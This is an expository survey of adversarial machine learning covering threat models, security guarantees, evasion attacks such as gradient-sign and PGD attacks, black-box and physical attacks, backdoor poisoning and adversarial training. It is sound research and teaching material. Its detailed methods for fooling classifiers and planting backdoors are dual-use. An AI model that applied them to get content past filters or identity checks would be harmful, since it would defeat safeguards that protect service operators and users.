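# Threat Models and Security Guarantees for Deep Learning Systems

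## What it means to attack a learned model

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. A spammer who rewords an advertisement until the filter lets it through is attacking a learned system, and so is someone who slips false examples into the data used to train the next filter. Deep learning, the family of methods behind today's image recognisers and language models, inherited these problems from older, simpler statistical methods, in which the basic ideas are easier to see. Researchers want to find out what an adversary can make a system do and, where possible, to establish guarantees that hold against every adversary of a stated kind.

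### Models, loss and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) uses the example of an intrusion detector, which takes an event on a computer network and labels it either "normal" or "intrusion". Most classifiers compute a score for the input and compare it with a threshold to choose the label. Inputs whose score equals the threshold form the decision boundary.

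The score depends on the input and on the model's weights, which are numbers set by training rather than by hand. A linear classifier has one weight for each feature of the input. A linear spam filter might add two points if a message contains "free", subtract three if it contains "seminar", and so on through its vocabulary. A deep neural network passes the input through many layers of such weighted sums, with a simple nonlinear function between layers, and can have billions of weights.

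To train a model, the designer collects examples with known labels (the training set) and picks a loss function, which measures how wrong an output is. The loss is usually zero when the output matches the label and grows as the output moves further from it. Training searches for the weights θ that minimize the average of loss(θ, x, y) over the training set, where x is an input and y is its correct label. Nobody can solve for that θ directly in a deep network, so the standard procedure uses the gradient, a list that gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A small step against the gradient lowers the loss, and training repeats this step many times.

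The owner then deploys the model on new inputs. In the simplest case, the weights no longer change. Some systems keep learning in use, which Barreno and colleagues considered a risk in itself, because an adversary can shape the changes and may do so slowly enough that the owner has trouble noticing.

A model's low loss on old examples is evidence of low loss on new ones only if future inputs come from the same distribution as the training set, an assumption Barreno and colleagues call stationarity. When it holds, the designer can get a fair estimate of the future error rate by testing the model on labelled examples kept out of training, but an adversary tries to make the assumption fail.

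### Average case and worst case

An early experiment on spam showed how much worse a learned model can perform under attack than on ordinary data. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to it. They trained a naive Bayes filter, a standard method at the time that adds up the evidence for spam word by word. On unaltered mail, the filter missed 94 spam messages and wrongly blocked two legitimate ones. They then simulated a spammer who had complete knowledge of the filter and could add up to 20 words to each message without changing the original text. The filter missed all 481 spam messages. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the filter missed 408.

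The filter was the same in all of those runs. Its detection rate of about 80 per cent was accurate for the spam in the collection but did not predict how it would perform on spam written to evade it. Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that anticipated the spammer's best move, and it missed only 93 of the padded messages. This improvement depends on both sides knowing each other's costs and on the spammer making the move the filter expects.

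Dalvi and colleagues distinguish attacks from concept drift, the tendency of data to change after deployment. Methods for handling drift allow the data to change over time, but they don't account for an adversary who changes it in response to the classifier. Dirt on a camera lens also causes errors, but where it settles doesn't depend on the model's weaknesses. A flaw that affects one input in a billion hardly matters when inputs arrive by chance, but it matters a great deal when someone can search for that input and send it as often as they like.

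Mądry and Kolter, in *Adversarial Robustness*, a tutorial from 2018, write the two standards next to each other. Ordinary training aims at a small value of

E[ loss(θ, x, y) ],

where E stands for the average over inputs as they naturally occur. Robust training aims at a small value of

E[ max over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where δ is the adversary's change to the input and Δ is the set of changes open to the adversary. The second expression is still an average over ordinary inputs, but each input now counts at the worst that anyone within the rules can do to it. A claim of robustness means nothing until its author has stated Δ, which is one part of the threat model, the description of what an adversary wants, can do and knows.

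Because deep networks are differentiable, an attacker can find a harmful perturbation δ with the same gradient methods used for training. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. As Mądry and Kolter point out, an attacker can hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient of the same loss with respect to the input, and adjust the input to increase the loss.

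A model can withstand random noise yet fail on smaller changes chosen to fool it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested a small network that reads handwritten digits and gets 1.54 per cent of test images wrong. On a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors on the training images, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 4.3 per cent of them. Changes computed specifically for this network averaged only 0.065 per pixel but made it wrong every time. Szegedy and colleagues describe such inputs as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image will rarely hit. A tester who adds random noise to a model's inputs and sees no harm has therefore learned very little about its security.

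Part of the reason for such blind spots lies in what training optimises. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper of 2013 that they later posted online, observe that where examples almost never fall, minimising the average loss puts little constraint on the score. The space of possible images is vast and any training set covers a sliver of it. Elsewhere the score can take more or less any value at no cost to the average, and an attacker is free to go there. (This can't be the full story for deep networks, where the damaging change may be too small to see, and explanations still differ.)

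Higher accuracy does not guarantee robustness to attack. *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by Biggio and Roli (2017), illustrates this with two hypothetical classifiers, the more accurate of which fails sooner as attacks get stronger. Szegedy and colleagues found a similar pattern in three linear digit classifiers. The most accurate, with 7.4 per cent test error, failed completely under changes averaging 0.062, whereas the least accurate, with 20 per cent error, did so only at 0.14. The pattern does not always hold. One of their neural networks had only 1.9 per cent error, yet it needed a change of 0.086, more than the most accurate linear classifier did.

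*Fundamentals of Quantum Machine Learning and Robustness* (2026) notes that computer scientists traditionally rate a problem by its hardest instances, and places classical supervised learning at the opposite, average-case end of the range. One practical reason for this difference is that a sample of test inputs is enough to estimate an average but not to establish a maximum. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) reports an "evaluation worst case", the worst result that a fixed search procedure found, because finite computing power cannot always reach the true worst case. A search that finds an attack shows that the model is vulnerable, but showing that no attack exists takes a proof, because a failed search may have missed one.

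### From spam filters to deep networks

Biggio and Roli date the first work in the field to the 2004 spam study, though they mention earlier experiments in which researchers fooled fingerprint readers with plastic-like fakes. The spam study assumed that the attacker had perfect knowledge of the filter. In 2005, Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* dropped that assumption and showed how an attacker could reverse engineer a linear filter well enough to beat it. That same year, Biggio and Roli report, spammers began putting their text inside images, where text filters could not read it. Defenders responded with software that extracts text from images, and spammers then covered the images in random noise, much like the distorted letters that websites use to keep bots out.

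"Can Machine Learning Be Secure?" (Barreno et al., 2006) offers a framework more than a yes-or-no answer. It covers attacks that corrupt training and attacks on a finished model, and it sets out possible defences that Barreno and colleagues called speculative. Much of the field's later vocabulary for classifying attacks comes from this paper.

Early attacks had mostly worked on linear classifiers, so it was still possible that more complicated models would be harder to attack. Biggio and colleagues tested this in 2013 on detectors of malicious PDF files, using 500 malicious and 500 harmless documents. The detectors counted keywords in a file's internal structure, and the simulated attacker could add keywords but not remove any. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear detector. The attack was much less successful against neural networks at first because of a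 weakness in its search, which followed the gradient and stopped where the network's score was nearly flat, far from the decision boundary. When the researchers also steered the search towards files resembling harmless ones, it could continue, and the networks' apparent advantage shrank.

Szegedy and colleagues extended the subject to deep networks for image recognition at the end of the same year and introduced the term "adversarial examples". They altered photographs so slightly that a person could hardly tell, and the network labelled every altered image in their best-known figure an ostrich. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) compactly defined such alterations as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations".

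These two papers drew so much attention that many later authors thought the field began in 2014. Biggio and Roli were already complaining about this in 2017, because newcomers kept rediscovering what spam and malware researchers had known for years. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey covering two decades, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) still find the misconception widespread.

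### Attacks on learning and attacks on software

A model is also a file on a computer, so people can attack it in ways that have nothing to do with learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the field by attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine learning systems. It leaves attacks on the underlying platform to ordinary cybersecurity and excludes flaws, such as inaccuracy, that cause failures without an adversary.

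A competitor who wants a company's model could break into the server and copy the weights, just as it could steal any other file. It could instead send the model many queries through its public interface and train a copy on the answers. Each query on its own looks like normal use. This second attack exploits the information that a model's outputs carry about the model, so fixing the server would not prevent it.

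The two kinds of attack call for different repairs. A programmer who finds an ordinary software bug can often identify the faulty lines and correct them. Dalvi and colleagues' spam filter had no such lines to correct, because it computed the score its designers intended and spammers exploited that score. Retraining a model may remove one weakness but leave others or create new ones.

Barreno and colleagues use "attack" for an action that targets the learner and "intrusion" for one that targets the computer system the learner protects. Fooling an intrusion detector is an attack in this sense, and usually a step towards an intrusion.

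The line between attacks on a learned model and conventional attacks on software is not always clear. NIST's list of what an attacker might control includes the learning algorithm's source code and the third-party libraries it depends on. Most people would call tampering with a library conventional sabotage, even if the aim is to corrupt a model. An organisation that defends against only one kind of attack remains vulnerable to the other, so the distinction is more useful for choosing which experts to consult than for deciding which threats to take seriously.

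Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used learning algorithms have no information-theoretic proofs of security, meaning proofs that hold however much computing power an adversary has. For whole systems, most defences are used because they seem to work. Narrower guarantees exist, for instance that no change below a certain size can alter one particular prediction. Their value depends on how closely the stated limits match what a real adversary can do.

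Researchers in mechanistic interpretability also study trained networks, to explain a model's behaviour by its internal representations and computations. They want to know how the network comes to label a photograph "ostrich", whether or not anyone has tampered with it, while security researchers want to know who can force that label and how large a change to the photograph it takes.

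## How an adversary is specified

A model can be secure only against a particular adversary. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide to testing defences, treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one there is often no experiment that could prove the defence wrong. For example, a developer who promises only that a filter is "robust" can dismiss any successful attack as unfair.

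Suppose a photo-sharing service runs every upload through a classifier that blocks prohibited pictures. Four people want to attack it. An uploader wants to post a picture that the classifier blocks, and sees only whether each attempt passes or fails. A contributor supplies some of the training images. A competitor pays for access to the classifier and wants to build a copy from its outputs. An employee can read the weights. A defence that stops one of them may not stop the others.

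### Stage, goal and capability

The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks first by the stage at which they happen. The contributor attacks at the training stage, before the filter exists, and the other three attack at the deployment stage, when the weights are fixed.

Vassilev and colleagues start their classification of attackers' goals from three kinds of harm that are standard in computer security. An attack on availability keeps other people from getting timely and reliable use of the system. The contributor could do this by supplying enough misleading images to make the filter block everyone's holiday photos. An attack on integrity makes the system produce the output the attacker wants, as when the uploader gets a prohibited picture through the filter. An attack on privacy extracts information about the training data or the model. The competitor's copying counts as a privacy attack in this scheme,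 even though no person's secrets are at stake. Security specialists in other fields would call this an attack on confidentiality, but machine learning researchers tend to use "privacy" for both.

Generative models, which produce text or images instead of labels, add a fourth goal, misuse, where the attacker wants the model to produce something its owner has tried to prevent. If the photo service also offered an image generator that blocks certain kinds of images, a customer who got it to produce them would be attacking it, even if nobody else's use of the service suffered.

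For models that predict labels, Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities. An attacker with training data control can insert or modify some of the training examples, and one with model control can change the weights. Test data control means altering the inputs that the trained model receives. Query access means sending inputs to the model and getting back labels or scores. Source code control covers the code of the learning algorithm and the libraries it uses. The last item, "label limit", is a restriction on whether attackers can choose the labels of the training examples they supply. For example, if a service's moderators label every contributed photo, an attacker who contributes photos can manipulate only the images.

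Some attacks require more than one capability. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries a chosen trigger. To plant and use one, an attacker who contributes training images must include altered ones and later submit a photo with the trigger on it. Vassilev and colleagues know of no other type of attack that requires control of both training and test data.

One list of attacker capabilities for generative models consists of training data control, model control, query access and resource control. An attacker with resource control can change the documents or web pages that a model will read. This is dangerous for language models because they receive instructions and data through the same channel.

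### What the adversary knows

In a white-box attack, the adversary has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture and any defences. In a black-box attack, the adversary knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send queries. Gray-box attacks fall in between, as when the adversary knows the architecture but not the weights. Knowledge is separate from capability. An insider who can read the weights has knowledge of the model, and one who can also overwrite them has a capability, model control.

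Researchers do not use "white-box" and "gray-box" consistently. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, collected conflicting definitions from papers at leading security conferences. One team used "white box" for an attacker who has the model but not its training data, while another used "gray-box" for an attacker who knows almost everything except the training data. The photo service's insider, who can read the weights but has never seen the training images, would be white-box for the first team and gray-box for the second. Listing what the attacker knows avoids this problem.

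Carlini and colleagues tell defenders to assume that the adversary knows exactly how the defence works, even if the adversary lacks the model's weights, as most real attackers do. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs' principle, after a work of 1883. A defence that relies on secrecy can fail permanently if one employee reveals how it works.

The principle allows some secrets. According to Carlini and colleagues, the defender must be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system. An encryption key meets both conditions, and so do random numbers generated anew for each prediction. A fixed list of random numbers added to the model's outputs fails the second, because an attacker can recover the list by subtracting the expected outputs from the actual ones. The photo filter's weights are a poor secret by this standard, because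 retraining is expensive and the competitor is already using queries to build something that does the same job.

### Attack and defence as a game

The parts of a threat model fit together as the rules of a game between two players. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe attacks on finished models in this way. The game can be written in four steps:

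1. The defender trains a model f and puts it into use.
2. The adversary learns whatever the threat model allows, which may be nothing, the answers to some queries, or all of f.
3. The adversary picks an action a from a permitted set A.
4. A stated condition W(f, a) decides the result. If it is true, the adversary wins.

In an attack on training, the adversary first changes the training set within stated limits, and the defender then trains on it without knowing what was changed.

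With invented numbers, the four adversaries of the photo service look like this:

| Adversary | Permitted actions | Knowledge | The adversary wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploader | Submit any photo, up to 50 times | Pass or fail for each attempt | The filter passes a photo that a moderator would prohibit |
| Contributor | Supply up to 1 per cent of the training images without choosing their labels; later upload photos | The type of model, but not its weights | The trained filter passes prohibited photos that carry the contributor's chosen mark |
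| Competitor | Send up to 100,000 queries | A score for each query | The copy agrees with the filter on 95 per cent of new photos |
| Insider | Change each pixel of a given prohibited photo by at most ε | All the weights | The filter passes the changed photo |

The uploader's row doesn't specify which picture the attack starts from. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish a troll, who wants to get any objectionable picture onto a site, from a harasser, who wants to post compromising pictures of one particular person. The harasser can crop or tint the picture but has to keep the person recognisable. The troll can start from any prohibited picture and switch to another when the first one fails. A filter that stops 99 prohibited photos in 100 will usually stop the harasser's first attempt, but it is little use against the troll, who only needs to find one photo that it misses.

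A guarantee is a statement about every action in the permitted set:

for every a in A, W(f, a) is false.

For the insider, the guarantee means that the filter blocks every version of the photo in which no pixel has changed by more than ε. For the contributor, it means that the filter still blocks the marked photos after training, whatever images make up the permitted 1 per cent. The competitor's action is a strategy, a rule for choosing each query based on earlier answers, and the guarantee must hold for every such rule.

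This statement does not mention what the adversary knows. If no permitted change gets a photo past the filter, reading the weights cannot help anyone find one. The guarantee would therefore also protect against an uploader who made only the small changes permitted to the insider, and against methods that nobody has invented yet.

The guarantee does not cover anyone who acts outside A. An uploader who shifts the whole photo sideways by one pixel makes a change that people barely notice, but it may alter many pixels by far more than ε. If the filter passes that photo, the uploader has beaten the filter, but the guarantee is still true. Carlini and colleagues likewise hold that an attack outside the stated threat model can be useful work but does not break the defence.

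The order in which the attacker and defender move also matters. If attackers had to commit to a method first, the defender could collect samples of its output and train a new model on them. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this gives the defender a large advantage. Finding a filter to stop each known attack is much easier than finding one filter that stops them all, and most researchers working on defences attempt the harder task.

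### Guarantees and test results

A deterministic guarantee means that no action in the adversary's set ever succeeds. Researchers can sometimes obtain one for a neural network by formal verification, which proves what the network will output for every input in a set. This takes a lot of computation, and Vassilev and colleagues doubt that it is yet practical for today's large models.

A probabilistic guarantee puts a ceiling on the adversary's chance of winning:

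for every a in A, Pr[ W(f, a) ] ≤ p.

The probability comes from random numbers that the defender draws, and the adversary may still choose the worst action in the set. A test error of 1 per cent is a different claim, because it is only an average over ordinary inputs. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much one record can change the result, leads to probabilistic guarantees that hold even for the worst action. With it, the photo service could limit how reliably anyone can tell from the filter whether a particular photo was in the training set. An adversary who can predict the random numbers may win with probability greater than p.

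A computational guarantee covers only adversaries with limited computing power. A winning action may exist, but finding it would take impractically long. Much everyday encryption depends on such guarantees, which assume that certain mathematical problems are hard. Cryptographic methods can also keep training data hidden while a model learns from it, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that people who query the finished model may still be able to extract information about the data. Even if the service encrypted the contributor's photos throughout training, the filter's answers could still reveal some of them.

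Empirical robustness is measured by testing, and it covers only the attacks that the testers ran. Suppose they take 100 prohibited photos that the filter normally blocks, and their best attack gets 12 of them through with changes smaller than ε. At least 12 photos are vulnerable. If a separate proof shows that 60 of the photos are safe against all changes of that size, at most 40 are vulnerable. The true number is between 12 and 40, and only a better attack or a better proof can narrow the range. A report that the filter is "88 per cent robust" gives only the most favourable figure. Gilmer and colleagues complain that published robustness scores are often bounds "in the wrong direction" for this reason.

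### How realistic the usual adversaries are

Much of the research on defences has concerned an adversary like the insider in the table. Gilmer and colleagues found much the same rules, often unstated, in well over fifty papers. The attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data and may change it by at most ε, measured by an ℓp norm, one of a family of mathematical distances. The attacker wins if the model then gives a wrong label. Many of these papers justified the limit by saying that people must not notice the change. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing example of a real product or service whose attackers would be bound by that rule.

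Some attackers can do more than subtly alter an existing image. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers will put up with it. Spammers can design an image from scratch. A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything up to its face recognition camera. A common example in the literature is a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it, but an attacker could more easily knock the sign over, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

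Gilmer and colleagues also tested a defence built for small changes against larger ones. The defence, the best then available for handwritten digits, had withstood many attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. When an attacker could alter the background freely but not the digit, the model's accuracy fell to zero. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, needed a median of six queries to cause an error. It required no knowledge of the model beyond whether each attempt had succeeded.

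One of the simplest attacks is to submit unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Many defences against small changes to an image increase the number of errors on unaltered images, so they make this attack easier.

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagreed with part of this argument. In his view, security depends less on how many errors a model makes than on how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and reuse them on other models. How much accuracy to give up on ordinary inputs should depend on how often attackers are present. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defended model was a better choice than an undefended one if attackers were present at least 7.1 per cent of the time.

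These arguments were mostly about hypothetical attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues, several of whom worked in industry, looked for real ones. A security company gave them records from its detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most targeted sites, so it sent them to human analysts. The researchers went through 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that looked like possible adversarial examples. Phishers had altered the style of the company's name on 25 of the 100, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left out the company name on 16. Some pages used several of these methods. None of the methods requires a gradient, and phishers have used similar ones for decades.

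Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that the study does not prove that attackers never use gradients. The study also examined only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would have missed any attack that made the detector accept a page with high confidence.

People who try to cheat identity checks also prefer simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a face recognition service that American state agencies used, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, submitted deepfakes, or used pictures of somebody else.

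Real systems also give attackers less information than a lone classifier does. At Facebook, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, a spammer had to get past checks for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts and unusual activity before reaching the content classifier. A blocked spammer usually could not tell which layer was responsible. The photo service's uploader might have the same difficulty, since "fail" could mean that the filter recognised the picture or that the account had posted too much.

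Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries, which can also mislead. In a 2021 contest, entrants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors. Four teams fully succeeded, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning team had two members and took 42 days to make its 320 queries, partly because it waited to see how its rivals were doing. The entrant who used 608 queries worked alone and finished on day 12. A criminal paying for labour might well prefer the 608-query attack.

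Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks on machine learning, or defences against them, published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of the papers, 89 per cent covered only deep learning, 63 per cent reported tests on images, and just 20 per cent included experiments on real systems.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of how open practitioners' systems are to the attacks described in research papers. Between April and July 2023, 271 practitioners anonymously answered some or all of its 43 questions. About a third (32.8 per cent) let outsiders send queries and see the outputs but not reach the training data or the model. A quarter (25.1 per cent) gave outsiders no access to anything. White-box evasion, which requires access to both the model and its inputs,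 was possible in 4.1 per cent of cases, compared with 34.6 per cent for evasion that requires access only to the inputs.

The survey also compared the number of queries that attacks need with the number that systems allow. Eight of the eleven black-box evasion attacks in the comparison needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8 per cent of practitioners reported a limit in that range. More than a third allowed no queries, about 15 per cent allowed fewer than 100, and about 15 per cent set no limit. An attack that needs 500 queries also works where there is no limit, so the mismatch is smaller than the 4.8 per cent figure suggests. In total, about 29 per cent of the systems allowed 100 queries or more.

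The gap was wider for attacks on training. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers, the attacker altered between 10 and 30 per cent of the training data, and in the other three the attacker altered more. Only 6.6 per cent of practitioners said that their training data was open to outsiders. However, 48.1 per cent took models from third parties and trained them further, so an attacker could compromise the model without access to their data. Grosse and colleagues concluded that all six types of attack they examined were possible somewhere, but that research is often "too generous with the attacker".

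These figures depend on what practitioners knew about their own systems, and most respondents worked for companies based in Europe or North America. The survey also left out people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT. Members of the public can query many chatbots freely, so the results may understate how exposed current systems are.

Even when an adversary can query the model, published success rates can be too high. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that some studies report success rates above 95 per cent with fewer than 1,000 queries, and finds that such attacks succeed less often against commercial cloud services.

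Gradients still matter because they speed up the search for a model's weak points, but slower methods may find them too. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without gradients could run much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best one. The paper does not test this assumption, but the logic is sound. In other settings, attackers have little chance to search at all. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues this for network intrusion detection systems, which are not built for outsiders to query.

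The evidence on real attackers is also relevant to Kerckhoffs' principle. Carlini and colleagues regard success against an attacker who is unaware of the defence as "an absolute bare-minimum". Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Both can be right, because a defence that relies on secrecy may prevent a good deal of fraud this year even though its owner cannot promise that it will still work once someone has studied it.

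*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) aims to build realism into the threat model from the start. The system's owner picks one type of attacker, such as an employee, a customer or an outsider, and answers questions about what that person can reach. Software combines the answers with success rates from published attacks and ranks the risks. In trials on six applications, the rankings closely matched experts' judgement. The method's main weakness is its reliance on published success rates, which may be inflated.

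### The case for small, formal problems

Carlini and colleagues accept much of this criticism, calling the ℓp threat model "highly limited" and agreeing that it is a poor match for real threats. They still consider it useful, because its exact rules allow researchers to make careful progress, and because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had intended it as a toy problem, hoping that a solution would carry over to harder ones. By 2018 that had not happened. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best defences worked by training directly against one kind of change and did not seem to help against others.

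The argument that failing the small test means failing the large one holds only if the larger set of actions contains the smaller. In the photo example it does, because the uploader can make every change that the insider can and many others. The uploader could therefore exploit any weakness that the insider finds, but may not know where to look. The larger set may not contain the smaller in malware detection, where researchers often make small changes to the list of features that a detector extracts from a program. Some of those changes may not correspond to any program that runs, so a detector could fail the formal test and still be hard to fool in practice.

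Studying worst cases is also useful when no attacker is expected. Random tests easily miss rare faults, so Carlini and colleagues suggest using an adversary to look for them. If a strong adversary tries hard to make a system fail and cannot, that is good evidence that chance will not cause a failure either.

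## Evasion: changing the input to a trained model

In an evasion attack, the adversary leaves the finished model alone and alters what goes into it. The photo service's insider, who can read every weight and may change each pixel of a picture by at most ε, faces this problem:

maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The attacker chooses only the change δ. Most research measures its size, ‖δ‖, in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input, so the attacker can change every value by the full limit at once. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, so a larger change to one value leaves less room to change the others. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to 8.

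An attacker who wants one particular wrong label can minimise the loss for that label instead. Researchers call this a targeted attack.

### Following the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the simplest method, the fast gradient sign method, in 2014:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y)).

Here ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry and shifts every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. The attack takes one gradient computation. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tried it on a network that classified 99.2 per cent of handwritten digits correctly. With ε = 0.3, accuracy fell to 6.4 per cent.

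A linear model shows why such small changes can have a large effect. Its score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ plus a constant. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 inputs. Suppose that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. To raise the score, the attacker adds 8/255 to each input with a positive weight and subtracts it from each input with a negative one. A single change moves the score by only about 0.0003, but all of them move it the same way:

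3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

In general, the largest possible shift is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. If the attacker chose the sign of each change at random, most of the changes would cancel and the typical shift would be roughly 0.017, about 55 times smaller. This helps explain why random noise did so little harm in Szegedy and colleagues' tests.

The example shows that even a simple model can be vulnerable if it has many inputs. Whether the label changes depends on how far the score starts from the decision boundary. A shift of 0.96 is enough if that distance is 0.5, but not if it is 5. Multiplying all the weights by ten would not make the label easier to change, because every score would grow by the same factor as the shift. The example does not explain why training produces these weights.

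For a linear model, one step is the best possible attack, because the gradient is the same everywhere. In a deep network the gradient changes as the picture changes, so a direction that raises the loss at first may stop doing so halfway. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

Here α is the step size, and Π projects the picture back to within the permitted distance of the original. For the ℓ∞ norm, Π resets any pixel value that has moved by more than ε to the nearest permitted value. The attacker usually starts from a random point within that distance and may repeat the search from several such points.

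PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst permitted change, because the loss can have many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The peaks it found were far apart but had very similar heights, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, but accepted that their search might have missed a few much higher peaks.

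### Attacking without the weights

An attacker without access to the model's weights can't compute the gradient but can estimate it from the model's scores. The basic method is to raise one pixel value slightly, query the model, lower the value slightly, query again, and divide the difference in loss by the difference in the pixel value. Doing this for all 3,072 values in a 32×32 color image takes 6,144 queries for one gradient, so practical attacks save queries by changing many values at once.

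If the model returns only a label, small changes to the input usually don't change the output. The Boundary Attack therefore starts from a picture that the model already labels wrongly and moves it in small random steps towards the picture the attacker wants to use. It keeps only the steps that preserve the wrong label.

A transfer attack may need no queries to the target before the final attempt. The attacker trains a substitute model for the same task, computes an adversarial example against it, and submits that example to the target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to have similar decision boundaries. According to Vassilev and colleagues, success depends on the target's own vulnerability and the substitute's complexity.

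An attack's success can also depend on which substitute the attacker uses. Mądry and colleagues had a defended CIFAR-10 network that labelled 87.3 per cent of unaltered images correctly. Seven steps of PGD against the network itself cut this to 50.0 per cent. Accuracy was 64.2 per cent when they computed the attack on a separately trained copy with the same defence, and 86.0 per cent when they used a copy without the defence. Testing only with the undefended copy would have made the network seem almost immune.

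### Attacks on physical objects

Someone who holds an object up to a camera does not control the pixels directly. The change has to survive different distances, angles and lighting, as well as the limitations of the camera. One solution is to optimise the average result over many simulated conditions:

maximise E[ loss(θ, t(x + δ), y) ] over δ,

where t is a randomly chosen transformation, such as a rotation or a change of viewpoint, and E is the average over those choices. This method is known as expectation over transformation.

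Vassilev and colleagues describe several physical attacks. In one of the first, researchers printed spectacle frames that made a face recognition system miss the wearer or mistake them for someone else. Another team fooled a road sign classifier with black and white stickers. The ShapeShifter attack fooled an object detector, which is harder than fooling a classifier because a detector examines many overlapping regions of a scene at different scales and the attacker has to succeed in all of them.

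A sticker changes a small part of the image by a large amount, so an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 does not cover it, and a defence built for that limit may offer no protection. Criminals can also use cruder physical changes. US prosecutors said in 2022 that a New Jersey man had worn various wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me's face recognition, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

### Adversarial training

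The most widely used defence is to attack the model during training and teach it the correct answers. Adversarial training looks for the weights that minimise the worst-case loss from Mądry and Kolter's tutorial, which makes it a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation is the defender's. In practice, training repeats three steps:

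1. Take a batch of training images and run PGD on each one against the current weights.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered images and their correct labels.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce that loss.

The attacks must be recomputed each time because an image that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem justifies the second step by showing that the gradient at the worst δ gives the right direction for reducing the worst-case loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real networks, because they are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate worst case, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss fell steadily anyway.

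Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps per image on CIFAR-10, and each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training update, so training took roughly eight times as much in total. Developers often use fewer steps for ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four ImageNet models whose developers had used three steps, and three of those models had been trained for 300 passes through the training set.

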